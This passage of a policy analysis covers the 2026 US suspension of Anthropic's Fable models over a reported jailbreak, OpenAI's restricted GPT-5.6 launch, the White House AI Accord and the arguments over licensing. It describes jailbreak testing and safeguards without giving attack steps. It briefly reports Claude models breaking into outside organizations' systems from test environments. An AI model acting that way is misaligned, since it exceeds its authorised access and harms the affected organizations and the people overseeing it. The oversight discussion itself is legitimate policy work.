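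To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also made Fable refuse more harmless programming requests. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed the change on X. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, began to return several days before Fable, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

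#### The part played by government testing

Testing under Anthropic's agreement does not seem to have prompted the directive. Anthropic wrote that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not say which American agency took part, though CAISI is the most likely. The government did not stop the launch, but acted three days later in response to work by a private company.

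Government testing probably helped to end the dispute. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published a statement, and Anthropic did not say whether the tests took place under its memorandum. If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards in place when its parent, the Commerce Department, acted. The public does not know whether CAISI gave that opinion before or after June 12.

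When the models returned, Anthropic promised to give "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work with the evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and report serious jailbreaks quickly. None of these promises lets the government block a release. Anthropic said they combined existing practice with new proposals, so CAISI may already have had some of this access.

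Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

A shared scale would have been useful in June, when the company and the government disagreed mainly about how serious the finding was. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. However, officials might not accept a scale written by the companies they are judging, and they would still need a rule for what score justifies withdrawing a model from public use.

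#### Whether export law allowed it

The legal basis for the directive was doubtful, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit. A user's future conversations with a model do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The department could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the bureau rescinded the Biden-era rule whose entry would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

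Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a fair argument for acting quickly, but it does not settle whether the rules covered a chatbot's answers. No court appears to have ruled on that question, and the department lifted the controls after 18 days.

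### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that the government had asked it to start with a limited release. It had also told the government who the partners were. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and said OpenAI had planned to release the models to everyone that day.

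Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) both report that officials vetted the partners. OpenAI said it had shared the list, which does not necessarily mean that officials approved it. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI made the models generally available the next day, ending a 13-day restriction.

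This was a request, and no legal order behind it has been published. The framework was not yet finished, so the request could not have come from it, though the June 2 order does describe early release to trusted partners. OpenAI may also have agreed because of what had just happened to Anthropic. An official had told Axios that other models then on the market did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos. A company about to launch a stronger model could have inferred that it might be treated the same way.

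It is unclear whether CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI described the preview as part of its "ongoing engagement with the U.S. government" and did not name an agency or mention its memorandum. It had given the government early access to GPT-5.5, so testing GPT-5.6 would have been normal practice. But OpenAI may have shown officials the model's abilities in a briefing instead. Even if CAISI tested the model, nothing public shows that a particular result led to the request.

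### The White House Accord

In the autumn the administration turned to the companies' own controls. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

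1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else.

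The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems in ways nobody intended. Mascellino connects that last point to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as the industry regulating itself. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

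The Accord set no dates. The White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the six companies on December 3 and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
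| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

As Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The promise about the board is even weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting. Neither account mentions publishing the audits.

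The Accord is separate from CAISI's agreements, though Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are in both. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but have no announced testing agreement. Press accounts of the Accord and the December meeting describe no role for CAISI in either.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order | White House Accord |
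|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Security agencies; full list not public | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
| Main subject | National security risks | Hacking ability | Whether the company's controls work |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and use |
| Who receives the findings | The company; other agencies under unpublished terms | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The board committee |
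| After a bad result | The company decides | No consequence stated in the order | The company is to fix the problem; no penalty |

An auditor can look at things CAISI usually cannot, such as whether staff ignored an internal warning. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and a private firm won't normally have access to classified information on foreign weapons. The two kinds of review would work best together. A company could give its auditor CAISI's findings and ask the auditor to check that the company had dealt with them. Neither the Accord, as reported, nor the December commitments call for this.

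### The argument over licensing

Supporters of voluntary testing think the agreements already give the government what it needs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this case the week Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed. It endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, two writers on AI policy, for companies to give CAISI access to models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release. The government could use that time to identify threats and organize a response, without a new law. In this view, a licensing agency would give every future administration a way to block releases for political ends.

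Both sides of this argument can cite the events of the summer. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet officials still felt unprepared three days after the launch. Early warning helps little if the government cannot strengthen its defenses in time, or if the testers' findings do not reach the people who make the decision. On the other hand, the administration imposed the controls on a company it was already fighting in court. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility, and acting out of hostility would be the kind of abuse the institute feared. But officials imposed the controls without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not remove that danger.

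Conner and others argue that the United States already has a licensing system. Conner thinks the export controls, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together mean that companies need permission to release their best models, though no single step created this system. He worries about how a president could use this power. Officials could approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or delay a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He presents both examples as hypothetical and concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested in June that the Fable episode might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

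The administration rejects this description, both in the order's disclaimer and in a statement quoted by the IAPP, in which a White House spokeswoman called the policy a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Strictly speaking, the administration is right, because a developer that releases a model without asking breaks no licensing rule. In practice, the difference may be small for the biggest companies. In September a senior official described US review before British testing as standard policy, which suggests that review had become routine. This does not prove that officials approve each release, and the two known cases both date from June.

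Some companies might prefer a real licensing system to this one. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the uncertainty made some people in the industry long for Biden-style regulation.

Other critics think the arrangements are too weak. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order lays the foundation for a workable mandatory system by creating a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but that the order then rules out such a system. The company decides whether to submit its model and can release it whatever the test shows.

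The events of June only partly answer this criticism. The government got Fable withdrawn within hours of giving an order, but the public had already been using it for three days. The order worked because Fable ran on computers controlled by Anthropic or its partners, and it would not have worked on a model that the public could download. Informal pressure also works best on companies that depend on the government's goodwill, and a developer willing to ignore voluntary testing may care less about that goodwill.

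A stronger power to block releases would also make mistakes more harmful. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government took a widely used product offline for 18 days over a capability that many other models also had.

Several of these critics conclude that Congress has to act. Just Security argues that a president cannot create mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The directive to Anthropic shows that the protection courts offer is limited. The Commerce Department cited an existing power, Anthropic obeyed at once, and the dispute ended before any court ruled on it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress legislates, developers can lose their main products with little notice.

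Anthropic takes a similar view, even though it was the company that lost its products. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

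A statute would not remove the risk of political misuse that worries the James Madison Institute, since the president would still appoint the officials who applied it. But it could make misuse easier to detect and challenge if it required officials to give written reasons and let companies appeal. The statute might face a First Amendment challenge, because courts could treat a model's software or answers as protected speech. A law with clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court would have a better chance of surviving that challenge than one that let officials act as they did on June 12, when they sent a letter that did not explain what was wrong.
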